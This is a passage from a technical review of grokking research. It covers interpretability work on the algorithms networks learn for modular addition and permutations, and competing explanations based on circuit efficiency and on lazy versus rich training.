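The columns always differ by exactly 1, so the scores can't show which method the network uses. Finding $\rho(ab)$ in the activations can't show this either. One entry of a permutation's 3×3 matrix records whether the permutation sends place 1 to place 3, so a network that tests cosets also contains the entries of a product matrix.

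Stander and colleagues therefore looked at individual neurons. In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on six, nearly all neurons had almost constant values on the cosets of some subgroup, which the matrix account does not predict. Accuracy fell to 0% when they reversed the sign of one input's values in the trained networks, which should destroy the cancellation, but stayed at 100% when they reversed both, which should preserve it. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which should recover the negative sums that a ReLU sets to zero, and the loss fell from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$.

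### Testing an explanation by proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) set a stricter test by turning an explanation of a network into a program that proves a lower bound on its accuracy. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of how the network works, but it is slow. A good explanation should make a shorter proof possible, but the bound has to allow for the largest error that anything left out of the explanation could cause.

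Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Checking every input took about $2^{47}$ operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that used part of the explanation of how the models work took about $2^{25}$ operations and guaranteed 95%. Shorter proofs, of about $2^{21}$ operations, guaranteed 70% or less, because small unexplained errors add up quickly in the worst case.

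In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the test to the dispute over permutations and found a structure that both earlier accounts had missed. Each neuron's values come from a small set of points that the representation's matrices only swap among themselves. For three objects, these points could be the corners of a triangle. The values 1, 0 and −1 in the example above are, up to scale, the horizontal positions of the corners when one side lies flat. Each value comes from applying a matrix to a corner, so it is a combination of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The values are also constant on cosets, because there are only a few corners.

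Proofs based on this account guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. Proofs based on the coset account alone guaranteed no more than 0% for any network. The new account also gave a guarantee of only 0% for roughly half of the networks, and many of these networks deviated from it in identifiable ways.

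Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and found effects in the same direction. So the interventions could have refuted the coset account but did little to confirm it. A failed proof is also weak evidence, since the program may have been too conservative. The best reading is that both groups described the weights correctly but neither had a complete algorithm.

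The combined account also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned the standard representation much more often than a variant multiplied by the sign, although both use 4×4 matrices. The smallest suitable set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the variant. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points, so it takes at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the variant.

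### The Pizza algorithm

In June 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn more than one algorithm for modular addition. They trained one-layer transformers modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to weight both inputs equally. Both kinds usually placed the numbers on circles, but the networks with fixed attention did not add the angles as Nanda's network did.

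Fixed attention can only add or average the two embeddings. The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint between them:

$$\cos\!\Big(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big)\cdot\Big(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the direction of the line determines the answer. A midpoint can lie on either side of the center, however, so the next step has to treat opposite points alike. An absolute value does this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one. The network also has to double the angle, for which Zhong and colleagues give the approximation $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$. The resulting score is

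$$\sum_k\Big|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Zhong and colleagues named the method Pizza because the midpoints for each answer fall into a pair of opposite slices. The score has the same form as the Clock's except for a factor, the midpoint's distance from the center, that depends on $a-b$. They proved that every symmetric combination of the sines and cosines of two angles contains this factor, so it follows from adding the embeddings before any nonlinear step.

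If two inputs lie nearly opposite each other, their midpoint is close to the center and the signal is weak. One of the decoded networks used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Take $a=12$ and $b=2$, so the right answer is 14:

| Frequency | Distance between inputs on the circle | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29/59 of a turn | 0.027 |
| 17 | 7/59 of a turn | 0.931 |
| 44 | 27/59 of a turn | 0.133 |

Frequency 3 contributes almost nothing to this question, and slight noise could reverse its ranking of the answers. Frequency 17 provides most of the signal. With equal weight on the three frequencies, the right answer, 14, scores 1.09, and the best wrong answers, 7 and 21, score 0.93. In a Clock, each frequency would add 1 to the right answer's score for every pair of inputs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network's embedding, the network answered 32.8% of questions correctly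 and failed at particular values of $a-b$.

### Which algorithm appears

Zhong and colleagues separated the two algorithms with two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a score responds to small changes in the embedding of $a$ and in that of $b$, using the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A Pizza adds the embeddings first, so the responses are the same. The measure was 99% in their example of a Pizza and 33% in their example of a Clock. Distance irrelevance uses the right answer's score $S(a,b)$:

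$$q=\frac{\frac1p\sum_d \operatorname{std}_a\,S(a,a+d)}{\operatorname{std}_{a,b}\,S(a,b)}$$

The measure is 0 if the score depends only on the difference between the inputs. It was 0.17 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention rate, which sets the mix between fixed attention (0) and ordinary attention (1). At a width of 128, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the rate increased. Wider networks switched at a higher rate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that attention favors the Clock because it can multiply, and that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention. After several tries at a width of 1,024, they also found a network that used the Pizza algorithm with fully ordinary attention, so the architecture makes one algorithm more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

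Gromov's solution shows that a network doesn't need attention to produce scores that ignore $a-b$. Zhong and colleagues also saw high distance irrelevance in networks without attention that received the two embeddings concatenated instead of added.

The Clock and Pizza algorithms do not account for every network that learns modular addition. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and with two to four layers only 6–12% did. In some of the others, the embedded numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out the algorithms these networks used. They also trained on 80% of all pairs to save time. Nanda's networks generalized immediately with that much data, so these experiments show which solution a network reaches but provide little evidence about the delay before generalization.

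### What the ReLU neurons compute

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling of the angle mostly by running all the inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained it from the weights. In Pizza networks, nearly every neuron receives a wave of one main frequency, shifted by some phase $\varphi$. Its output weights form a wave of the same frequency shifted by almost exactly $2\varphi$. The phases of a group of neurons are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

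$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\Big[\cos\Big(\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\Big)\Big]\cos(w_k c+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\frac23\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The identity holds because cutting off the negative half of a wave creates a component at twice its frequency. The output weights, with their doubled phase, pick out that component, and the other components cancel when the neurons are added. Gromov's condition $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$ gives the same doubling when both inputs have the same phase, so two networks with different activation functions follow the same phase rule.

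Yip and colleagues checked the pattern in 150 more transformers. They also bounded the approximation's error without running all $p^2$ inputs, in time that grows only with the number of neurons plus $p$. They counted a bound as meaningful if the error was smaller than the signal, which is a fairly lenient standard.

They also explained why the scores of some Pizza networks look more like a Clock's than the formula predicts. The neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which helps where the main one fails. In the example above, 12 and 2 are nearly opposite at frequency 3 but next to each other at frequency 6. This account fills the largest gap in the description of Pizza networks. It doesn't explain the 79 neurons left over in Nanda's original network, which had ordinary attention.

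### An approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. By the Chinese remainder theorem, a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Each remainder restricts the number to a coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common.

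A prime modulus has no factors to use in this way, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets as sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle of one frequency. At frequency 17 modulo 59, neighboring numbers on this circle differ by 7, because $17\times7=119$ leaves a remainder of 1. The numbers nearest to 14 are therefore 7 and 21, the best wrong answers in the Pizza example. One frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and other frequencies, with different neighbors, single out the right number.

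They also proved how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network gives equal weight to $m$ frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least $q$, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m>\frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2q)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

The required number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of $p$. The bound is loose. For $p=113$, $q=0.5$ and $\delta=0.48$, it gives 11 frequencies, but Nanda's network reached about the same lead with five. The proof also assumes the Clock's scores, which lack the factor that weakens a Pizza's scores on some input pairs.

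The experiments cover networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. The number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In both Clock and Pizza networks, nearly every first-layer neuron received one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$ at the same frequency. Replacing these neurons with their fitted waves left accuracy at 100% in most settings. For the composite modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets.

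These results also show what affects the number of key frequencies, which Nanda and Lieberum had left unexplained. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs used nearly all the available frequencies, while adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduced the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why this happens.

McCracken and colleagues' template unifies the earlier findings partly by leaving out what distinguishes them. It requires neurons with waves at several frequencies but doesn't specify how the waves combine, so it cannot predict whether the scores will depend on $a-b$. They conjecture that the template extends to all groups, citing Stander's coset circuits for permutations. But they did not test groups between modular addition and permutations, and Wu and colleagues' failed proofs suggest that cosets alone don't fully explain the permutation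 case.

### Ordinary addition in language models

Pretrained language models also represent numbers with waves. Ordinary addition has no modulus, but finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* that low frequencies mainly approximate the size of the answer, while high frequencies determine properties such as whether it is even. Models they trained from scratch on addition used only low frequencies and were less accurate.

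Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found numbers arranged along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line that tracks size. They propose that the models add using a version of the Clock, and support this with interventions on the helix. Fourier features therefore also occur outside networks trained on one small table. Neither result concerns delayed generalization.

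### What a theory can rely on

The form of the solution is the safest premise for a theory of grokking. In the networks that researchers have decoded, neuron activations are waves, mostly of one frequency per neuron, and the scores combine terms of the form $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. These waves are a well-supported target for a theory to derive, provided the strength of each term can depend on $a-b$. The relation between input and output phases is also well supported in networks without learned attention.

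The key frequencies are a poor basis for general claims, because the random starting weights affect which ones a network uses and the architecture affects how many. The multiplication in the attention heads Nanda studied is even less general, because a network with modestly different attention can use the Pizza algorithm instead.

Much of this uncertainty doesn't affect theories that compare the efficiency of generalizing and memorizing. Neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm has to store more as the training set grows, so a theory that relies only on this property is compatible with either. If a theory relies on the exact weight norm, researchers have to calculate that norm for a particular architecture.

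## The explanation from competing circuits, September 2023 onward

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind propose that a network contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, both of which fit the training data. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly, but that circuit needs smaller weights to produce the same scores. Weight decay therefore shifts the network from memorizing to generalizing.

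### Efficiency

Under cross-entropy, larger scores lower the loss even after a perfect fit, but they require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with a smaller weight norm.

Varma and colleagues worked out a simplified case in which the two circuits give identical scores on the training questions and the network adds their outputs. Let $g$ be the strength of the generalizing circuit and $m$ that of the memorizing one, and let $P_g$ and $P_m$ be their norms at strength 1. In a ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^\kappa$. A circuit of strength $g$ therefore has norm $g^{1/\kappa}P_g$, and the total penalty is

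$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(g^{2/\kappa}P_g^2+m^{2/\kappa}P_m^2\right)$$

The rest of the training loss depends only on the sum $g+m$, so the best division is the one with the lowest penalty for a given sum. If $\kappa\ge 2$, that means putting everything into the more efficient circuit. If $\kappa<2$, doubling a circuit's strength more than doubles its penalty, so it is cheaper to use both, in the proportion

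$$\frac{g}{m}=\left(\frac{P_m}{P_g}\right)^{2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The simulation uses $\kappa=1.2$, $P_g=1$ and $P_m=2$, which makes the generalizing circuit eight times as strong as the memorizing one. For a total strength of 9, the penalty without the factor $\lambda/2$ is 156 for memorizing alone, 39 for generalizing alone and 36 for the mixture of the two.

This explains where training should end, but not why it takes so long. Varma and colleagues built the delay into the simulation by making each strength the product of two numbers, an idea from a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. The gradient on each number is proportional to the other, so a strength grows slowly if both numbers start near zero. One number started at 0 in both circuits. The other started at 1 in the memorizing circuit and at 0.005 in the generalizing one. The generalizing circuit barely grew before step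 2,500, then replaced the memorizing one, and the test loss fell late. When the two circuits started with equal values, the test loss fell along with the training loss. When the generalizing circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell.

The simulation shows that these assumptions are enough to produce grokking, but Varma and colleagues leave open why a real network would learn the general solution more slowly. In a 2024 interview on AXRP, Varma suggested that each memorized answer is useful on its own, while the parts of a general circuit are useful only together.

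### The critical dataset size

Nanda and colleagues had already argued that only the memorizing solution becomes more complex with more data. In Varma and colleagues' terms, the memorizing circuit becomes less efficient with each new answer it has to store, while the generalizing circuit's efficiency stays constant.

With only a handful of examples, memorizing is presumably more efficient than generalizing. There should then be a critical dataset size, $D_{\text{crit}}$, at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Weight decay favors memorizing below this size and generalizing above it. Changing $\lambda$ multiplies both circuits' penalties by the same factor, so it shouldn't move $D_{\text{crit}}$, although it can change how long the network takes to settle. Varma and colleagues could test this threshold.

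"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" used one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with nearly the same architecture and settings as Nanda's. It produced networks that only memorize by training on random answers, and networks that only generalize by using large training sets and checking that more than 95% of the norm of the scores came from the waves $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. At a given score, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm when the training set was larger, but the generalizing networks did not.

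The results varied considerably with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues speculate that some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others. A network learning real addition can store one answer for both $a+b$ and $b+a$, but it can't use this shortcut when the answers are random.

### Ungrokking

If a network that has generalized continues training on fewer than $D_{\text{crit}}$ examples, weight decay should push it back toward memorizing. Varma and colleagues called this predicted loss of generalization ungrokking. To test it, they trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued on a subset. In one set of runs, they compared seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494, with ten random seeds each.

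On small subsets, test accuracy fell to near zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The change from high to low test accuracy was sharp and came at the same subset size for every weight decay tested. Many networks trained on nine other tasks, including permutations, also ungrokked, and for most tasks the threshold again did not depend on weight decay.

This is the best evidence for the theory. Neural networks often forget old skills when they train on new data, but here the researchers only removed examples, and the general solution still fit all the remaining ones. The parallelogram theory of Liu and colleagues doesn't explain why the network would change, because good embeddings still satisfy every remaining equation. Nor does a random walk explain why a network that had reached a good region would leave it only below a particular dataset size.

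The prediction was qualitative, however, and Varma agreed on AXRP that the theory does not give a value for $D_{\text{crit}}$. The networks had also first trained on the whole table, so they had not gone through a delayed jump. That matters little for which circuit dominates, but it means the experiment tests the efficiency part of the theory and not its account of the delay.

### Semi-grokking

Near $D_{\text{crit}}$, a network might settle on a mixture of the two circuits, and its test accuracy would then rise late but only partway. Varma and colleagues called this semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, one of which reached a test accuracy of 83%.

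Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of steps and then generalized fully. A run with 1,532 examples reached about 55% test accuracy at step 8 million and stayed there for 10 million steps. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its test accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suggest that training had produced a more efficient generalizing circuit. They also guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training.

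According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the theory predicted both ungrokking and semi-grokking, and both were confirmed. This gives the theory too much credit for semi-grokking. The theory also allows a single circuit to win at $D_{\text{crit}}$, so a failure to find mixtures would not have counted against it. Taken literally, the scaling rule even favors a single winner here, because signals in this transformer pass through more than two layers of weights.

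The two experiments also gave different thresholds. Networks that were ungrokking reached about 70% test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network trained from scratch reached the same accuracy with about 2,000. If $D_{\text{crit}}$ depended only on the task and the architecture, these numbers should match. Varma and colleagues concluded that $D_{\text{crit}}$ is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns. On small datasets, networks that started from a general solution always ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training from scratch had not reached the best available solution.

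Nanda's networks did not generalize within 40,000 steps when they trained on 20% of all pairs, or about 2,550 examples. Similar networks in these runs generalized from fewer examples after millions of steps, so Nanda's may only have needed more training.

### What the theory took from the decoded network

The idea of two competing solutions predates the decoding of the circuit. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues date Shah's informal version to 2021. Shah argued in a February 2022 comment on Pope's post *Hypothesis* (2022) that if a network keeps changing after memorizing, it cannot yet be assigning a probability near 1 to every right answer, since its gradients would then be almost zero. Shah also suggested that simple mathematical tasks may allow only two solutions, memorizing the answers and learning the true rule, with nothing useful in between.

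Varma and colleagues cite the algorithm Nanda and colleagues decoded as evidence that a generalizing circuit exists, and the progress measures from the same work as evidence that the circuit develops slowly. The two groups were in contact before either paper appeared. Nanda and colleagues thank Shah, Varma and two of their coauthors for feedback, and Varma and colleagues thank Nanda and Lieberum, so it is hard to say which group influenced the other on any particular point.

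Varma and colleagues also used the decoded network to measure the circuits. They attributed the part of the scores made of waves in $a+b-c$ to the generalizing circuit. Nobody had worked out how the network memorizes, so they attributed the rest to memorization. By this measure, the generalizing circuit's share rose steadily with the size of the training set. They acknowledge that the measure is imperfect, since both circuits favor the right answer on training questions and the waves can pick up some of the memorized signal.

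The theory accounts less well for Nanda's cleanup phase, because it compares the circuits' final strengths and explains little about how the network moves from one circuit to the other. In the simplified version, test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% when the generalizing circuit's scores overtake the memorizing circuit's. Real networks pass through intermediate accuracies, which Varma attributed to the generalizing circuit being more confident on some questions than on others. Memorization then has to fade further, as in the cleanup phase, before the network gets every question right.

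The main argument requires only that some general solution, not necessarily the Fourier algorithm, be more efficient than memorizing once there is enough data. The ungrokking results on permutations also don't depend on how a network adds. The decoded circuit is therefore evidence for the theory and a measuring tool, but not a premise. As a measuring tool, it applies to fewer networks than the theory does. In a pure Pizza network, only about 90% of the norm of the scores lies in the waves $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, because of the extra factor that depends on $a-b$. Such a network would fail the 95% check even though it generalizes perfectly.

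The explanation depends more on weight decay than on any particular algorithm. Varma and colleagues call this reliance the explanation's biggest limitation, since some networks grok without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent is implicitly biased toward the same efficient circuits, but they didn't test this. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with runs in which the weight norm grows during grokking.

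### Learning speed and model size

Six months earlier, Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) had proposed similar ingredients in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*. (In double descent, test performance improves, gets worse and then improves again as training continues or models get larger.) They describe a network as a set of patterns, each of which classifies a growing share of the training examples:

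$$p_i(t)=\frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-\beta_i(t-b_i)}}$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the largest share the pattern can reach, $\beta_i$ is its learning speed and $b_i$ is the time when it grows fastest. The model has three patterns: a fast heuristic that generalizes, a fairly fast pattern that overfits, and a slow pattern that generalizes and that training eventually favors. Changing only how much the heuristic and the slow pattern can explain turns double descent into grokking.

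A similar heuristic appears in real networks. On division modulo 97, networks learned early that 0 divided by anything is 0, which briefly raised test accuracy above chance. Two circuits are therefore too few to account for this task. But the model assumes the circuits' speeds and the final preference among them, so it describes the curves more than it explains them.

Davies and colleagues also predicted that grokking would occur as models get larger, not only as training gets longer. They trained transformers of different widths for 400,000 steps, and test accuracy improved only at widths well beyond those needed to fit the training set.

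Song and Ye (2026) measured the speeds of generalization and memorization separately in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for each of the ten primes from 97 to 139. For each size, they recorded how long a model took to generalize on division and how long it took to memorize the same number of random answers. They defined the onset of grokking as the smallest size at which models generalized late for all ten random seeds.

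A model could be large enough to memorize its training set and still not grok. These models could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so memorizing the training set for $p=113$ requires roughly 55,000 parameters. Models somewhat larger than the minimum still generalized immediately, because they learned the rule faster than they could memorize. Increasing model size sped up both processes, but it sped up memorizing more, and grokking began near the size where both took the same time. Across the ten primes, the predicted and observed sizes at which grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the observed size was typically about 32% smaller than predicted.

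Song and Ye fitted formulas to the two times and extrapolated. The formulas predicted that no model of any size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. None of the sizes they tried grokked consistently at 193, 197 or 199, but they found five exceptions to the prediction at 173, 181 and 191. The trend agrees with Nanda's runs at $p=401$, which generalized immediately at every weight decay.

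These results support the assumption that grokking requires memorizing to be faster than generalizing. They don't show that a network contains two circuits, because Song and Ye timed memorizing and generalizing in separate training runs. Song and Ye point out that a network learning division may also be memorizing, which could affect how long it takes to generalize. Their method uses no knowledge of the decoded algorithm.

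### How separate the circuits are

The clearest physical separation between circuits comes from a different task, sparse parity. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on a version where only three of the 40 input values mattered. They removed the neurons with the smallest input weights until the network's predictions changed. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, six neurons were enough to reproduce the predictions in three runs, and eight were enough in the other two.

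The weights of these few neurons started to grow rapidly just before the jump, while those of the other neurons slowly shrank. Around the same time, the small group alone began to reproduce the whole network's predictions, and the rest of the network got worse at reproducing them. This looks like one subnetwork taking over from another. Merrill and colleagues believe that the growth caused the takeover, but they did not intervene on the growth.

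They also found that the earlier, larger subnetwork was "not exactly memorizing". On modular addition, test accuracy before grokking was already above chance, at the level expected if the network had learned that $a+b=b+a$ and otherwise memorized the training examples.

Varma told the AXRP podcast that treating the memorizing and generalizing circuits as independent is "completely unrealistic", and that in networks that do modular addition, the weights that contribute most to the norm during memorization overlap far more than chance with those that contribute most after generalization. A network therefore can't simply turn one circuit down and the other up, but this doesn't undermine the efficiency argument as long as the simplified version, which treats the circuits as independent, predicts the outcome.

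In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks on half of the addition table modulo 113 and replaced up to 80% of the training answers with wrong ones. Large networks fitted the wrong answers, and at 80% noise they appeared not to have learned addition. Liu and Lu then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's output weights and the same frequency in its input weights. The filtered networks answered nearly all test questions correctly. The discarded frequencies mainly preserved the memorized wrong answers.

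The filter is unlikely to have created the solution by itself, because pure waves add correctly only if their phases match. In these networks the phases approximately followed Gromov's rule, $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$, so the weights contained a general solution, although the memorized answers hid it.

Selecting whole neurons improved test accuracy far less than the frequency filter did. Liu and Lu ranked neurons by inverse participation ratio, as Doshi and colleagues had done, and by the largest contribution each could make to the output. Both rankings helped more when there were few wrong answers. Memorization and generalization thus share neurons in these networks, and separating them requires knowledge of the Fourier solution. Even then the separation is incomplete, because the ReLU acts on the sum of both parts and the outputs of the two filtered networks do not add up to the original's.

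## The explanation from lazy and rich training, October 2023 onward

Varma and colleagues' explanation depends on weight decay and assumes a memorizing circuit that nobody had decoded. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation that does not require weight decay and describes memorizing more precisely. They argue that a network first fits its training data using its random initial features, and generalizes later, when it begins to change those features.

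### Lazy training

A network's output $f(w,x)$ depends on its weights $w$ and its input $x$. The gradient $\nabla f(w,x)$ lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. If training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values $w_0$, this list hardly changes, and

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

Training is lazy as long as this approximation holds. The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the entries of $\nabla f(w_0,x)$, and training changes only their weights. In rich training, the features themselves change.

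What a lazy network predicts for unseen inputs depends on its neural tangent kernel,

$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla f(w_0,x')$$

A training step on $x'$ moves the output for $x$ by an amount proportional to $K(x,x')$. Learning one answer therefore helps with another only if the two inputs are similar under the kernel, which the random starting weights fix before training begins.

Very wide networks train lazily, and so do networks with large starting weights. Kumar and colleagues mostly controlled laziness more simply, by multiplying the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha=100$, the weights have to move only about a hundredth as far to change the output by a given amount, so the gradients change less along the way. As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the linear approximation becomes exact. They also subtracted the network's starting output and divided the learning rate by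 $\alpha^2$, so that early training ran at the same speed for every $\alpha$.

### A polynomial that a kernel learns slowly

Their main example is a regression task in which everything can be calculated. The input is a list $x$ of $D$ random numbers, each with variance $1/D$, and the target is $\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2$, where $\beta$ is a fixed direction that the network has to discover. The network has $N$ neurons with weight vectors $w_i$:

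$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}h_i^2\right),\qquad h_i=w_i\cdot x$$

The target is a pure square, so a small $\varepsilon$ gives the network starting features that suit the task badly. For a wide network, the kernel at the start of training is

$$K(x,x')=x\cdot x'+\varepsilon^2(x\cdot x')^2$$

The eigenvalues of a kernel measure how readily it learns different types of function. Here the eigenvalue is $1/D$ for linear functions and $2\varepsilon^2/D^2$ for nearly all quadratic ones. (The paper's main text prints $\varepsilon$, but the derivation in its appendix gives $\varepsilon^2$.) The number of examples a kernel needs is roughly the inverse of the eigenvalue, so learning the target takes about $D^2/(2\varepsilon^2)$ examples.

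With $D=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, that is 5,000 examples. This is close to the 5,050 coefficients of a quadratic function of 100 inputs, as expected for a kernel that does not favor some coefficients over others. A network that can change its features needs to find only the 100 numbers in $\beta$, which takes on the order of $D$ examples. Between those two amounts of data, a lazy network will fail and a rich one can succeed, so a network that starts lazy and becomes rich should generalize late.

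Kumar and colleagues could follow this change during training, because the test loss depends on just two summaries of the weights. One is the average weight vector $\bar w$. The other is the matrix $M$, the average of $w_iw_i^\top$, which records how the weights spread over different directions. The test loss is

$$\frac14\left(\frac{|\beta|^2}{D}-\frac{\alpha\varepsilon}{D}\,\text{Tr}\,M\right)^2+\frac{1}{2D^2}\left|\alpha\varepsilon M-\beta\beta^\top\right|^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{D}|\bar w|^2$$

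From left to right, the terms measure the error in overall size, the error in direction, and a linear part of the output that the target doesn't have. A network that gets just the size right, with the correct total weight but no preferred direction, has only about a third less test loss than one that always outputs zero, and it does hardly better than one that always guesses the average answer.

In the runs that grokked, the linear part grew first. The starting kernel learns linear functions most easily, so the network used them to fit its training examples, and the test loss rose. After one or two thousand steps, the weights began to line up with $\beta$, the error of direction fell, and the test loss fell with it. These runs used plain gradient descent without weight decay.

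The delay changed with each ingredient as the account predicts. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and lowering $\alpha$ removed it. When $\alpha$ was very large, the final test loss was poor because the network never changed its features enough. A smaller $\varepsilon$ also lengthened the delay, but it improved the final result because bad starting features largely force the network to learn better ones. With 50 training examples the network failed to generalize, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together.

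In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept random inputs and changed only the target, using eigenvectors of the starting kernel ordered from easy to hard. The network generalized at once on the easiest, grokked on the 70th and never generalized on the 100th. This is good evidence that grokking depends on how well a network's starting features match its task. But the polynomial runs show a mild version of grokking. The network fits its training data only imperfectly in the lazy phase, and the delay is a gap between two loss curves rather than a long stretch of perfect training accuracy.

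### Grokking while the weights grow

Kumar and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, again with squared error, plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network trained on 90% of the pairs, leaving only 53 for testing. It grokked while its weight norm rose, and the norm also rose in the polynomial task.

These runs rule out a falling norm as a general cause of grokking, as Gromov's run without regularization already suggested. Kumar and colleagues also reject the efficiency theory's central claim, that a general solution needs a smaller norm than a memorizing one. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the theory compares circuits at equal scores, and a network's norm can grow simply because its scores are still increasing. They did not train a purely memorizing network to the same final loss and compare norms. Their runs also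 lack the cross-entropy and weight decay that the theory assumes, so they show where it stops applying more than they refute it.

Kumar and colleagues also explain *Omnigrok*'s results differently. They argue that large starting weights delay generalization by making training lazy, and that any other source of laziness should have the same effect. On the handwritten-digit task, they kept the enlarged starting weights and lowered $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.0001$ the delay disappeared. In the polynomial task, multiplying the starting weights by $s$ had about the same effect as multiplying the output by $s^2$. A theory in which generalization is delayed until the weight norm reaches a favorable value does not predict this.

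### The decoded transformer

Kumar and colleagues ran a test on modular addition with cross-entropy by retraining the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had decoded, using different values of $\alpha$. The delay was barely visible at $\alpha=0.15$ and lengthened as $\alpha$ increased. Increasing the weight decay $\lambda$ shortened it. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\lambda=1$, the transformer grokked after a long delay. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 removed the delay, and then raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back.

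Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training. A lazy network keeps its kernel fixed only if its weights move in a coordinated way, and weight decay shrinks every weight regardless of that coordination. The efficiency theory also fits these runs. With a larger $\alpha$, the network can produce the same scores from smaller weights, so weight decay takes longer to put memorizing at a disadvantage.

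Kumar and colleagues also read Nanda and colleagues' measurements as showing that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the weight decay $\lambda$. In an earlier theorem by Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, the kernel changes at a rate proportional to $\lambda$, and Kumar and colleagues present the match as an exact prediction. *Omnigrok*'s formula predicts the same relation, so the measurements aren't evidence for one account over the other.

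A more direct test went against the lazy account. Kumar and colleagues compared the transformer, the network whose circuit researchers understand best, with its own linear approximation during training. The two diverged early, which indicates that the transformer did not memorize lazily, yet it still grokked. They attribute this to weight decay and conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is "a sufficient but not necessary mechanism" for delayed feature learning.

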